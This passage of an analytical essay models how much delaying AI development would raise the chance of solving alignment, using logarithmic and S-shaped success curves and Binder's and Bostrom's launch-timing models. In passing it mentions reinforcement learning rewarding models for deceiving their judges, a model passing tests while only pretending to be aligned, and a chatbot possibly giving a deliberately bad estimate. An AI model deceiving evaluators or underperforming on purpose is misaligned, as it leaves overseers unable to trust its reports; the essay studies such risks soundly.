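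If researchers knew of a slow method that was sure to work after a total of 100,000 researcher-years, the chance of success would rise gradually while they looked for something quicker, then jump to 100% when they reached that total. In the growing field, it would reach 32% after ten years and 100% during the eleventh, so a government would have an overwhelming reason to extend a ten-year delay by one more year. Nobody has such a method for alignment, but finding even a very laborious one would make the case for delay far stronger.

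The problem may also be impossible. In reply to a reader, Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating the chance of success on the assumption that the problem is solvable, then multiplying by the probability that it is. That probability should also fall as work continues without success. Suppose alignment initially had an 80% chance of being solvable and, if solvable, a difficulty spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10 million researcher-years. After 10,000 researcher-years, the field has covered half of that range. Half of the solvable cases would already have ended in success, so without a solution the chance that the problem is solvable falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. The steady field's chance over ten years then falls from 16% to about 11%, and no amount of time could raise it above 67%.

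Research that falls short of a full solution can still be useful. In October OpenAI published a proof that ruled out exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis in a quarter of the region where they could have existed. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, said nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the whole hypothesis. Many results that had depended on unproved assumptions immediately became theorems. The full proof of the hypothesis came about six weeks later.

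Partial progress on alignment may be useful even without a complete solution, as Amodei believes it is for interpretability. Safety in most industries comes from many layers of precaution. A 10% chance of a complete solution and a certainty of removing 10% of the risk are equally good on average, but they differ in what researchers can learn along the way. If progress is gradual, researchers may be able to see how far they have come and revise their estimate of what remains, whereas if everything depends on reaching an unknown threshold, they learn only that they haven't reached it yet.

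### When failure is ambiguous

A total of researcher-years also leaves out how the effort was divided among ideas. Ten thousand years spent on one idea is different evidence about a problem's difficulty than ten thousand years spread across fifty. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models the choice between continuing with an existing approach and looking for a new one. A researcher can pay a fixed cost at any time to think of a new approach, which is either valid or flawed. Only valid approaches can succeed, and work on one produces a breakthrough at a constant average rate, which is lower if the problem is hard. The researcher doesn't know which approaches are valid or whether the problem is hard.

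If the difficulty were known, the best policy would be to give each approach a fixed amount of effort, then drop it for good and try another. When the difficulty is unknown, returning to earlier approaches is worthwhile. In one of Wu's examples, the researcher works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on a second until 2.12. If neither has worked, the researcher divides their effort between the two until 2.25, then looks for a third. The second failure suggests that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem the first approach might have failed even though it was valid.

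The effect on belief can be small. With one set of values that Wu plots, a unit of failed work on the second approach raises the chance that the first is valid from about 20.1% to only 20.8%. Still, the effect is a reason not to abandon an alignment method permanently after a few years of work that produced little.

Whether researchers should ever stop trying new approaches depends on what "hard" means. If a hard problem just takes longer to solve, Wu finds that they should never stop, even if they would not have started had they known it was hard. Eventually, they become convinced that all their approaches were flawed. A flawed approach fails whether the problem is easy or hard, so they learn nothing about difficulty from those failures and are about as hopeful about a new approach as they were at the start.

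If "hard" means impossible, there is a limit to how many approaches are worth trying. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the problem is impossible and that otherwise each approach has a 50% chance of being valid. The chance that the problem is impossible rises to 47% after three approaches have failed completely, and to 78% after five. Two people can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to continue after the same alignment proposals have failed, because one thinks the worst case is a problem that takes a long time to solve and the other thinks it is an impossible one.

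Wu's researcher has no deadline, only a preference for earlier success, so the model can't be used to work out how many approaches to try in five years. It does suggest that urgency can either speed up or delay a switch to a new approach. When the difficulty is known, a little impatience makes the researcher switch sooner, but a lot makes them stay with old approaches longer to put off the effort of thinking of another.

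### Placing alignment on the scale

Chris Olah, of Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, marked trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. (P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) The curves on his diagram show how different groups spread their beliefs along the scale. The "Anthropic" curve peaks between the steam engine and Apollo and has a second, smaller peak near impossible. A single log-uniform box can't represent two peaks, but a box combined with some probability that alignment is impossible comes fairly close.

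Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, holds a view close to that curve. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that alignment would be near the easy end if developers only had to train away faults they can detect. But he thinks it is still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program, and that little evidence has emerged against this. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

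Roger Dearnaley tried to put numbers on the labels in *How hard a problem is alignment*, the essay that put alignment at 10% to 20% done. He had AI chatbots estimate how many person-years each problem took, or has taken so far:

| Problem | Estimated person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 1700 to 1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 |
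| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

Dearnaley then compared how far each field had got after as much work as alignment has had. After 3,600 person-years, in about 1870, steam engineers had the safety valve and much of thermodynamics, though most of the detailed work was still to come. Rocketry had reached the V-2 after the same amount of work, and after 27,000 person-years, in about 1954, it had an improved missile that could fly 200 miles. Dearnaley judges that alignment is less advanced than steam-engine safety was and more advanced than rocketry was, so it is probably harder than the first and easier than the second, unless it needs a fundamentally new idea.

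These are weak estimates. The figure for alignment combines several chatbot answers that disagreed widely. One answer from Claude was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years, and one from ChatGPT was 12,000 to 26,000. Dearnaley found no clear reason for the gap and wondered whether one of the models was deliberately giving a bad answer. He kept the lowest and highest figures, which sensibly acknowledges the uncertainty but doesn't improve the estimate.

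The comparisons are also uneven. The steam-engine figure counts only safety work, about two thirds of it by boiler inspectors, while the Apollo figure counts all of rocketry, including the work of getting a rocket to fly. The judgement that alignment is further along than rocketry was in 1954 rests partly on how seriously investors now take advanced AI, which is evidence about progress in building AI rather than in aligning it.

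P versus NP shows that person-years can be the wrong unit for measuring a problem's difficulty. Dearnaley guesses that solving P versus NP will take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in all, roughly as many as steam-engine safety and far fewer than Apollo. Olah's scale still ranks it as harder than Apollo because it seems to need an idea that few people are able to look for, and a government could not get that idea by hiring 400,000 engineers.

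If alignment is like that, most of the work so far may not count. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 researcher-years went into the right kind of research, and the amount of such research needed is log-uniform up to 10 million researcher-years. If the field stayed the same size and kept the same mix, it would double its relevant work in five years and raise its chance of success by 7 percentage points. If everyone moved to the right kind of research, relevant work would reach 21 times its current total over the same period, and the chance would rise by about 31 points. Redirecting effort would help far more than adding to it, but only if people could tell which research was the right kind.

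*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* makes another objection to measuring difficulty by total effort. In 1769, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes and allegedly drove it into a wall. Later engineers could add brakes, but if the first superintelligent AI has an equivalent fault, people may not get the chance to fix it. Several readers replied that a problem people must solve on the first attempt simply ranks as harder on Olah's scale, and one read the scale as little more than a count of person-hours.

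The readers are right that a larger D can include the extra care that a first attempt needs. But the model also assumes that researchers recognise success when they reach it. If they can mistake a partial method for a complete one, they may stop at 30,000 researcher-years when the true difficulty is 300,000. The formula would then give the correct chance of having a solution by the deadline, but would not cover whether developers would wait for one.

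### Whether the work will finish in time

Dearnaley assumes perhaps 5 to 20 years are left and would like the work done within five, but he thinks it very likely won't be. He thinks the outlook is much worse with only two years and no pause. If there are ten years, the problem is closer to steam-engine safety than to Apollo, and the field grows much faster, he thinks "we might actually be OK".

He forecasts how much of the task will be done, not the probability of finishing it, but the logarithmic model can turn the same inputs into chances of success. The midpoint of his range for work so far is about 10,000 person-years, which is also the starting point of the worked example. At the field's present growth rate, total effort reaches two and a half times its current level in five years, which gives a 13% chance of success. At 50% growth, it reaches four times its current level, which gives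 a 20% chance. On these assumptions, his plan to more than double the field's growth rate would raise the chance of success by about 7 percentage points.

That figure depends heavily on numbers nobody knows well. Suppose, following his conclusion, that alignment is certainly harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo, and that its difficulty is log-uniformly distributed between 30,000 and 3.5 million person-years. If researchers have done 10,000 person-years of work so far, the chance of success in five years is zero at the present growth rate and 6% with faster growth. If they have done 27,000, the chances are 17% and 27%. If they have done only 3,600, the chance is zero at either growth rate.

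Dearnaley also expects a long final stretch in which researchers know roughly what to do and slowly reduce the remaining chance of failure. Steam-engine safety and Apollo both needed a lot of such work near the end. This known minimum of routine work makes success within five years less likely than logarithmic returns would imply. It also makes early growth in the field more important, since people who start training in year four will do little of that work by year five. He thinks the main obstacle to faster growth is money, not a shortage of candidates. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, rose from 460 for summer 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later.

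## S-shaped chances and outcomes that time cannot change

For a field of constant size, logarithmic returns make the first years of research the most valuable. Many people who think alignment is nearly hopeless instead assume a logistic success curve, an S-shaped curve that is flat when the chance of success is near 0%, steep around 50% and flat again near 100%. On their view, the early years add almost nothing, and the large gains come only once success is about as likely as failure.

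### Steady progress in log odds

If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance has log odds of 0, a 90% chance about 2.2 and a 1% chance about −4.6. The model assumes that every year adds the same amount, a, so that after t years

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + at

where b is the log odds at the start. Plotting p against t gives the S-curve, and its slope at any point is

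a × p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. If a is 0.5, each year multiplies the odds by about 1.65:

| Chance now | Chance after another year | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 15.5% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 62% | 12 |
| 90% | 94% | 4 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 |

An extra year adds about 19 times as much to the chance of success when that chance is 50% as when it is 1%. A field that starts at 1% needs just over nine years to reach 50%, and it spends nearly five of them getting to 10%.

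In 2022 Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect progress of this kind. He supposed that alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold θ. Nobody knows in advance how good the research will be, so he gave its quality a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has slightly fatter tails. If μ is the mean and s measures the spread, the chance of clearing the threshold is

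P = 1/(1 + e^(−(μ − θ)/s))

and the log odds are simply (μ − θ)/s. Work that raises μ by one unit adds 1/s to the log odds, whether the threshold is just ahead or very far away.

People who disagree about how hard alignment is can therefore agree on how much progress a discovery represents. Christiano imagined that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, put the risk of catastrophe at 99% while he put it at 20%. If researchers then found a practical way to make sense of what an AI system knows, Christiano's estimate might fall from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The log odds of success would rise by about 0.8 for Christiano and 0.7 for Yudkowsky, so they would nearly agree on the amount of progress. But the risk would fall by ten percentage points in Christiano's estimate and only one in Yudkowsky's. If a year's delay would produce such a discovery, Christiano would value that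 year ten times as much as Yudkowsky would.

A reader of that exchange compared the problem to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning the first digit makes a lucky guess ten times as likely, however many dials there are. With three dials, the chance rises to 1 in 100, but with ten it rises only to 1 in a billion.

The agreement is exact only for a logistic distribution. With a normal distribution, a shift large enough to raise 50% to 62% would raise 1% to 2.2% instead of 1.6%, and one in a million to about 4.5 in a million. Pessimists would then think the same work adds more to the log odds than optimists would.

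Christiano's argument is also stated in units of research quality, and converting these to years requires another assumption. If quality rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of total effort, a field of constant size adds less to the log odds each year. For example, if each doubling of effort doubles the odds, a chance near zero rises roughly in proportion to effort. Each early year then adds about the same amount to the chance of success, and the curve has no flat stretch at the bottom.

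### Working at the bottom of the curve

When the chance of success is near zero, even a large proportional change in it is hard to notice. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a company building merchant drones. A security expert warns that if the boss rushes the product to market, the chance of a secure system could fall tenfold, "from 0.0% to 0.0%". The expert thinks a secure version would need at least 50% more development time or two more years, whichever is less. But the extra time would achieve little under a boss who doesn't understand security, and a better-funded rival with a similar boss would also achieve little.

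By 2022 Yudkowsky thought alignment was in this position. He proposed that people measure their contributions by how much they raise humanity's log odds of survival. Doubling the odds adds one bit, so raising the chance from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. He meant this partly as a way to stay motivated. He also hoped it would discourage desperate schemes, because someone who values small gains has less need to believe that an unlikely plan will save everyone.

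When a person compares projects with known effects on the same problem, they can use either log odds or probability, because the project that raises one most also raises the other most. When the effects are uncertain, maximising average log odds can give the wrong answer. One reader compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss is better, since it gives 0.55% overall. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only 0.32%, so someone maximising average log odds would turn it down, and might even avoid learning how bad the situation was.

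Yudkowsky replied that probability is what matters in the long run and log odds are a short-run guide. He compared using log odds to a gambler's habit of staking only a fraction of their money on each bet. It makes sense for people who expect many more chances to improve their odds and don't expect any single one to add much probability. A close deadline weakens this defence because it leaves fewer opportunities to build on a small gain.

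He also used the ordinary S-curve to decide how hard to work. He said he had worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed around 50%, because the curve was steeper there, and that he was now taking some time off.

### The case that we are on the steep part

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, disagreed that humanity was stuck at the bottom of the S-curve. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field working on misalignment barely grew and made no very surprising discoveries. He believed many outcomes were possible, and extra effort is most valuable in that situation.

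He reasoned that AI systems at roughly human level might be easy to align. Developers could use known measures, such as training some AI systems to argue that others are dangerous. Large numbers of aligned systems could then do alignment research, help enforce safety standards and collect evidence of danger. He considered three common arguments that this was hopeless, including that AI would outgrow its supervisors too quickly, and thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. The chance of success could still be low. If the arguments are independent and each has a 40% chance of being right, there is only a 22% chance that all three are wrong.

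Part of Karnofsky's optimism came from how companies trained their models at the time, with a lot of text prediction and very little reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its results, so it can reward the model for deceiving the people who judge those results. Karnofsky guessed that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning over time, and they have.

His view affects which work looks useful. Someone who thinks only a miracle can help will concentrate on buying time for one and recruiting brilliant people who might produce it. Karnofsky thought that better security, safety standards and relations with regulators would also raise the chance of success. But he wrote that humanity could be doomed even if these efforts went as well as anyone could reasonably expect, and could be fine even if they went about as badly as possible. If those two cases are the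 likely ones, effort matters much less than it would on the steep part of the curve.

### Betting on the worlds where success is possible

Pessimists can also keep ordinary probabilities and concentrate on the scenarios in which they could still succeed. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the chance of success is one in a thousand, but gives 5% to the possibility that it is 50%. If a year adds 0.5 to the log odds in both cases, about 91% of the year's expected value comes from the case where the chance is 50%.

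*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends a strategy along these lines. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is losing badly should work out which unlikely draws would still allow a win (the "outs") and plan for one of them. The essay accepts Yudkowsky's aim of raising the log odds and disagrees with him mainly about what keeps people motivated. It warns against staking everything on one clever scheme, and says that people may need to spend most of their time looking for outs, such as new alignment strategies, very talented researchers or ways to gain time.

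Readers pointed out that card players know what is in their deck, but nobody has a list of all the ways alignment might succeed. People who pursue the one way they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. One reader noted that gaining much more time could look like an out (a remaining way to win), and that people could easily imagine bad plans for this with very harmful side effects. Such a plan seems reasonable to anyone who assumes there is no other way to win. Another reader doubted that the approach would work for a hundred people without shared leadership, because they would often work at cross-purposes.

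Yudkowsky's own objection is that the probabilities of unlikely assumptions multiply. In the drone dialogue, a character who can't see how to win suggests assuming that the expert is wrong, since they could win only if that were true. The expert replies that a person might get away with this once in a lifetime. If five assumptions each have a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all of them hold is only 0.03%. The card-game essay answers that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so working on one of them is legitimate even if the others are unlikely. This seems right to us, as long as people still account for how unlikely the others are. A researcher whose method would matter only with a cooperative company and a two-year delay should multiply its value by the chance of getting both.

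### How an even chance can hide a flat curve

A 50% chance of success can be an average over very different worlds. Suppose we give 45% of our credence to worlds where failure is certain, 45% to worlds where success is certain and 10% to worlds where the odds are even. The overall chance is still 50%, but another year helps only in the worlds with even odds. If it adds 12 percentage points there, it raises the overall chance by 1.2 points, a tenth of what it would add if we were sure the chance was 50%.

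Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives the general rule. It is about good futures, particularly whether humanity will achieve a mostly great one if it survives, but the same mathematics applies to alignment. One of its examples is a campaign for a city council bill that has about an even chance of passing. Lobbying the council members may work if they are undecided, but it will probably achieve much less if they will follow a mayor who has already made a decision that the campaigners don't know.

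Let p be the true chance of success, which we don't know, let p̄ be our average estimate of it, and let α be the log odds that one unit of effort adds. The expected gain from that unit is

α × [p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)]

where Var(p) is the variance of our estimates. In the 45–45–10 case this is α × (0.25 − 0.225), or 0.025α, compared with 0.25α if we were sure of the 50%. Since a variance is never negative, uncertainty about the true chance can only lower the expected gain for a given average.

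For flourishing, Forethought puts most of the probability on values of p near zero, about 10% on values between 0.1 and 0.95, and a little on values near one. This lowers the expected gain from effort by about 60%, which Forethought calls surprisingly small for an outcome that looks almost predetermined. It guesses that the reduction is smaller for human survival, because people have more evidence about survival, such as nuclear near misses that suggest it isn't guaranteed. Alignment has more to do with survival than with flourishing, so the 60% figure probably doesn't apply to it.

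The formula also assumes that α doesn't depend on p, but in alignment it might. A year's work could add less to the log odds in the hard worlds, because researchers there lack a good place to start, or it could add more, because one good idea would make progress possible across the whole field.

Over longer periods, it matters a lot whether success in the hard worlds is impossible or only very hard. The table shows three beliefs that all give a 50% chance of success today. As before, each year adds 0.5 to the log odds wherever success is neither impossible nor certain.

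| Belief | After 1 more year | After 10 more years |
|---|---|---|
| The chance is 50% in every world | 62% | 99% |
| 45% of worlds at 0%, 45% at 100%, 10% at even odds | 51% | 55% |
| 45% of worlds at 1%, 45% at 99%, 10% at even odds | 52% | 82% |

The last two beliefs are almost indistinguishable for a government considering a one-year delay, but they differ by 27 points over ten years. An advocate of a long halt therefore needs to argue that alignment is very hard in the worst worlds rather than impossible, but evidence of slow progress so far is consistent with both.

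Failure is "certain" in a world if no available amount of work or time would prevent it, which is a different claim from physical determinism. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks physics has probably fixed the outcome already, but he doesn't see that as a reason to give up while people don't know which outcome it is. A critic replied that chance events affect who is born and who falls ill, and so how much good alignment work gets done. If no such event in the past fifty years could have changed the outcome appreciably, the critic argued, then Soares's own career couldn't either, and he would do more good by fighting malaria. Soares agreed that his choices are meaningful because of the worlds whose survival depends on them.

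One writer who edits AI safety research donates to a malaria charity for a similar reason. They see many possible worlds where the problem never arises or solves itself, many where humanity is already doomed, and too few in between. A reader objected that such confidence would require a very detailed model of the risk, which nobody has. The problem might well be one that leads to catastrophe by default but that a thousand researchers could solve in ten years. This is a good argument against treating the worlds in between as extremely rare, though it doesn't show that they are common.

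Some easy worlds may also belong in the middle. Hubinger accepts that people could still fail if alignment is easy, but doesn't expect them to. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that people would probably die even then, unless governments and developers start taking the risk of extinction more seriously. If so, extra time could help in the easy worlds by giving governments and developers a chance to change their approach.

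Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* divides the possibilities in much the same way, into optimistic scenarios where existing methods are largely sufficient, pessimistic scenarios where alignment is essentially unsolvable, and intermediate scenarios where catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort could prevent it. Anthropic expects safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenarios. In the pessimistic ones, it would gather evidence that safety methods can't work, so that the world's institutions could stop the development of dangerous AI.

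A year spent gathering that evidence could be very valuable even though it would do nothing to solve alignment. If, for illustration, the year gave a 20% chance of proving that failure is certain and bringing about a permanent halt in the 45% of worlds where this is true, it would prevent catastrophe in 9% of all worlds. A year of ordinary progress adds 1.2 points.

But the proof might come too late. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. It therefore puts some of its hopes in interpretability, which might reveal whether a model that passes every test is only pretending to be aligned. Leike, quoted by Transformer, says developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. So good results with today's models are weak evidence about which scenario we are in.

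### What a lost year costs

The curves also differ in how the value of a year changes as the deadline approaches. The next table shows how far a field's chance of success falls, in percentage points, when its window shrinks by a year. The logarithmic column uses the steady field from the earlier worked example, which has done 10,000 researcher-years of work and adds 2,000 a year. The S-curves start from the chance of success if the deadline were today and gain 0.5 in log odds a year.

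| Change in the window | Logarithmic returns | S-curve starting at 1% | S-curve starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 years to 9 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 0.4 |
| From 5 years to 4 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| From 2 years to 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 10.9 |

With logarithmic returns and steady effort, losing a year reduces the chance of success more when fewer years remain. The same is true on the upper half of an S-curve. At the bottom of an S-curve, losing a year reduces the chance less when fewer years remain, because they are too few to reach the steep part. The logarithmic result also depends on the field staying the same size. If total effort grows by 25% a year, as in the other half of that example, each lost year reduces the chance by about 3.2 points, however many years remain.

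The shape of the curve therefore affects how long a delay has to be to do much good. Under logarithmic returns, the first year added to a two-year window is the most valuable. It adds 1.9 points, and eight extra years add 11. On the S-curve that starts at 1%, the first extra year adds only 1.7 points, but eight add 57. A pessimist of this kind has little reason to fight for a delay of a few months but a very strong reason to fight for one of ten years, and may also prefer to plan for late deadlines.

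The chance of success today is a poor guide to which curve applies. With two years left, it is 4.9% on the logarithmic curve and 2.7% on the S-curve. On either curve, alignment will probably fail, and one more year would add less than two percentage points. But with ten years left, the chance of success is 16% on the logarithmic curve and 60% on the S-curve.

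## How much safety a delay would buy

A longer window raises the chance of success on every curve so far, but waiting also carries risks. While governments or companies hold AI back, people keep dying of old age and disease, and a war or an engineered pandemic may strike before a safe superintelligence can help prevent it. The yearly risk of such losses is the background hazard. The right length for a delay depends on how long each extra year of safety research removes more risk than the background hazard adds.

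### When waiting stops paying

In 2021 Binder proposed a minimal model of this choice. People can launch superintelligence whenever they like. If the launch succeeds, the background hazard ends, and if it fails, everyone dies. Let h be the background hazard and r the launch risk, meaning the chance that a launch would fail. Safety research lowers the launch risk at a proportional rate of k a year, so after t years

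r(t) = r₀e^(−kt)

The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

W(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − r(t))

and it changes with time at the rate

e^(−ht) × [kr − h(1 − r)]

The first term in the square brackets is the launch risk that research removes. The second is the chance of success that the background hazard destroys. They balance when

r = h/(h + k)

While the launch risk is above this level, people should wait, and once it has fallen to this level, they should launch.

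Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of human extinction each year, and research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year. Further delay then stops improving the odds of survival once the launch risk falls to about 1%. If the risk today is 20%, the best delay is about 30 years, which raises the chance of surviving both dangers from 80% to 96%. Most of that gain comes in the first 10 years, which would raise the chance to 92%. Waiting 20 years would raise it to 95%, so launching after 20 years instead of 30 would lower the chance of survival by less than one percentage point.

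Suppose instead that h is 2.5%, the constant yearly risk of death that leaves a person 40 more years on average. The gain and loss from waiting then balance at a launch risk of 20%, so people should launch today. Another year of research would lower the launch risk by two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die in that year, and each of them had an 80% chance of surviving a launch, so the loss is also two points. A 30-year wait would cut a person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from 80% to 47%.

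Everything about alignment is the same in both cases. Changing the question from whether humanity survives to whether a particular person does is alone enough to move the best launch date by 30 years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes Binder's optimum as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This form of the rule applies to any success curve. The table applies it to the example above and to three earlier ones: the 2022 estimate of a 50% risk that falls by one point a year, the S-curve that starts at 1%, and the steady field with logarithmic returns.

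| Success curve | Best launch if h is 0.1% | Best launch if h is 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, falling 10% a year | In 30 years, at 1% risk | Now, at 20% risk |
| 50% risk, falling one point a year | In 50 years, at no risk | Now, at 50% risk |
| S-curve starting at a 1% chance of success | In 22 years, at 0.2% risk | In 15 years, at 5% risk |
| Logarithmic returns, steady field | In about 250 years, at 43% risk | In 20 years, at 77% risk |

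Someone at the bottom of the S-curve should wait at least 15 years for either value of h. The first year adds only 0.6 percentage points to the chance of success, but that is a 60% increase, and someone whose chance is so low loses little by waiting. With logarithmic returns, research eventually becomes so slow that further waiting loses more than it gains, so even the best launch date can be one when the launch will probably fail.

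People also face different hazards. A government that sees a 1% yearly risk of its own destruction would launch an AI once the risk of doing so fell to about 9%, though humanity as a whole would do better to wait until it fell to 1%. If researchers then found a quicker way to reduce the risk to 9%, this government would launch sooner, at the same risk as before.

### The best date for people now alive

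Bostrom's model counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves future generations for later work and says a final judgement would have to include other considerations. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because he assumes medicine could then hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

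If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would lengthen the average life as long as

(1 − r) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

When people can also choose the date, average remaining life is longest if they launch once the risk has fallen to

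r = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

where m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the risk after a successful one (1/1,400). This is Binder's condition with h at 2.5% and a small correction. The next table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One of them, 31.4 years, is a correction by a reader who rebuilt the model and found that the published figure of 14.3 was a slip.

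| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now | 95% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
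| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, the deaths during a year of waiting outweigh the risk it removes, so people should launch even at a high risk. With progress of 1% a year, launching is best in the model at any risk below 69%. If progress is very fast, people should wait for a much lower risk, but they reach it within a year or two. The waits are longest between these extremes, when the starting risk is high and research lowers it slowly but steadily.

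Bostrom then varies what people want from their lives, and the recommended wait can change widely. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the basic model recommends launching at once. If people discount each future year by 3%, the centuries after a launch count for less, and the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the model again recommends launching at once. If people also value each extra year less the more years they already expect, the best wait is 4.4 years.

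The recommended launches would still be dangerous by ordinary standards. In the last of these versions, if research lowers the risk by 10% a year, people who start at a risk of 50% or more should launch when it has fallen to about 21%. If research halved the risk each year, they should wait until it reached about 4%.

The best launch date also differs between people. By the formula above, with 10% progress, someone who expects to live another ten years should accept a launch risk of 48%, while someone who expects to live another sixty should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

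A constant 2.5% annual risk of death gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many of the deaths in the near future. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die each day, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people are young enough that their risk is low now and will rise later. At a death rate of 0.8% a year, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about ten years, rather than the eight months found with 2.5%. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive would age during the delay and die at a higher rate, but it would still be years. So even on a view that ignores future generations, the case for launching almost immediately is weaker than the table implies.

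### A short pause once the system exists

The basic model lets people launch at any time and assumes that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a later version. Phase 1 runs from now until developers have a system they could deploy. Researchers have to work on weaker models during this time, so progress is moderate. Phase 2 begins when the system exists, and he divides it into four parts:

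- In phase 2a, which lasts weeks or months, researchers can examine the real system for the first time and progress is very fast.
- In phase 2b, which lasts about a year, they have made the easiest discoveries but still progress quickly with the system's help.
- In phase 2c, which lasts several years, progress falls back to about its phase 1 rate.
- In phase 2d, which has no end, only slow fundamental research remains.

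In his examples, he assumes that the launch risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year from then on. The first 1.3 years of a pause would cut a 50% risk to 26%. At the 5% rate, another five years would cut it only to 20%.

This is why he recommends a short pause at the end. If the system existed today and phase 2c progress were 5% a year, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. These three pauses end exactly when phases 2a, 2b and 2c end, so his advice mostly follows from his guess about how long the burst of progress will last. If researchers kept making fast progress for three years, the best pause would probably last about three years.

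Changes in the death rate matter less, unless they are large. If near-finished AI doubled the risk of death, the pause for a 20% starting risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. If medicine had lowered the risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the pause for a 50% starting risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to about 15 with a low discount rate.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment. In one example, phase 1, the period before the system exists, would last five years by default and lower the risk by 5% a year. With a starting risk of 50%, the optimal policy in the model is to skip phase 1 if possible, then pause for 1.3 years. Launch would then come 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed.

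On these numbers, rushing through phase 1 and then pausing means launching at a risk of 26%, compared with 20% for going through phase 1 at the normal pace and taking the same pause. If competition prevented the pause, the risk would be 50% after rushing and 39% at the normal pace, so someone who is unsure whether a pause will happen has good reason not to speed up beforehand. The example also assumes that researchers would make the same rapid progress on the finished system without the five years of earlier work. That seems doubtful, since the earlier work would presumably produce many of the methods they would use.

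### Launching on the results of tests

A fixed launch date is a poor plan when people don't know how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, the starting risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by another 20%, developers run a test that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, then decide whether to launch or keep working.

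If the system existed today, it would be launched after an average of 1.4 years if the true starting risk were 1%, and after 8.9 years if it were 99%. Tests lengthen the average pause in this example from 3.9 years to about 5 and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. With faster progress in phase 2c, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raise the average risk, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing is still worthwhile in that case because people can launch the safer systems years earlier.

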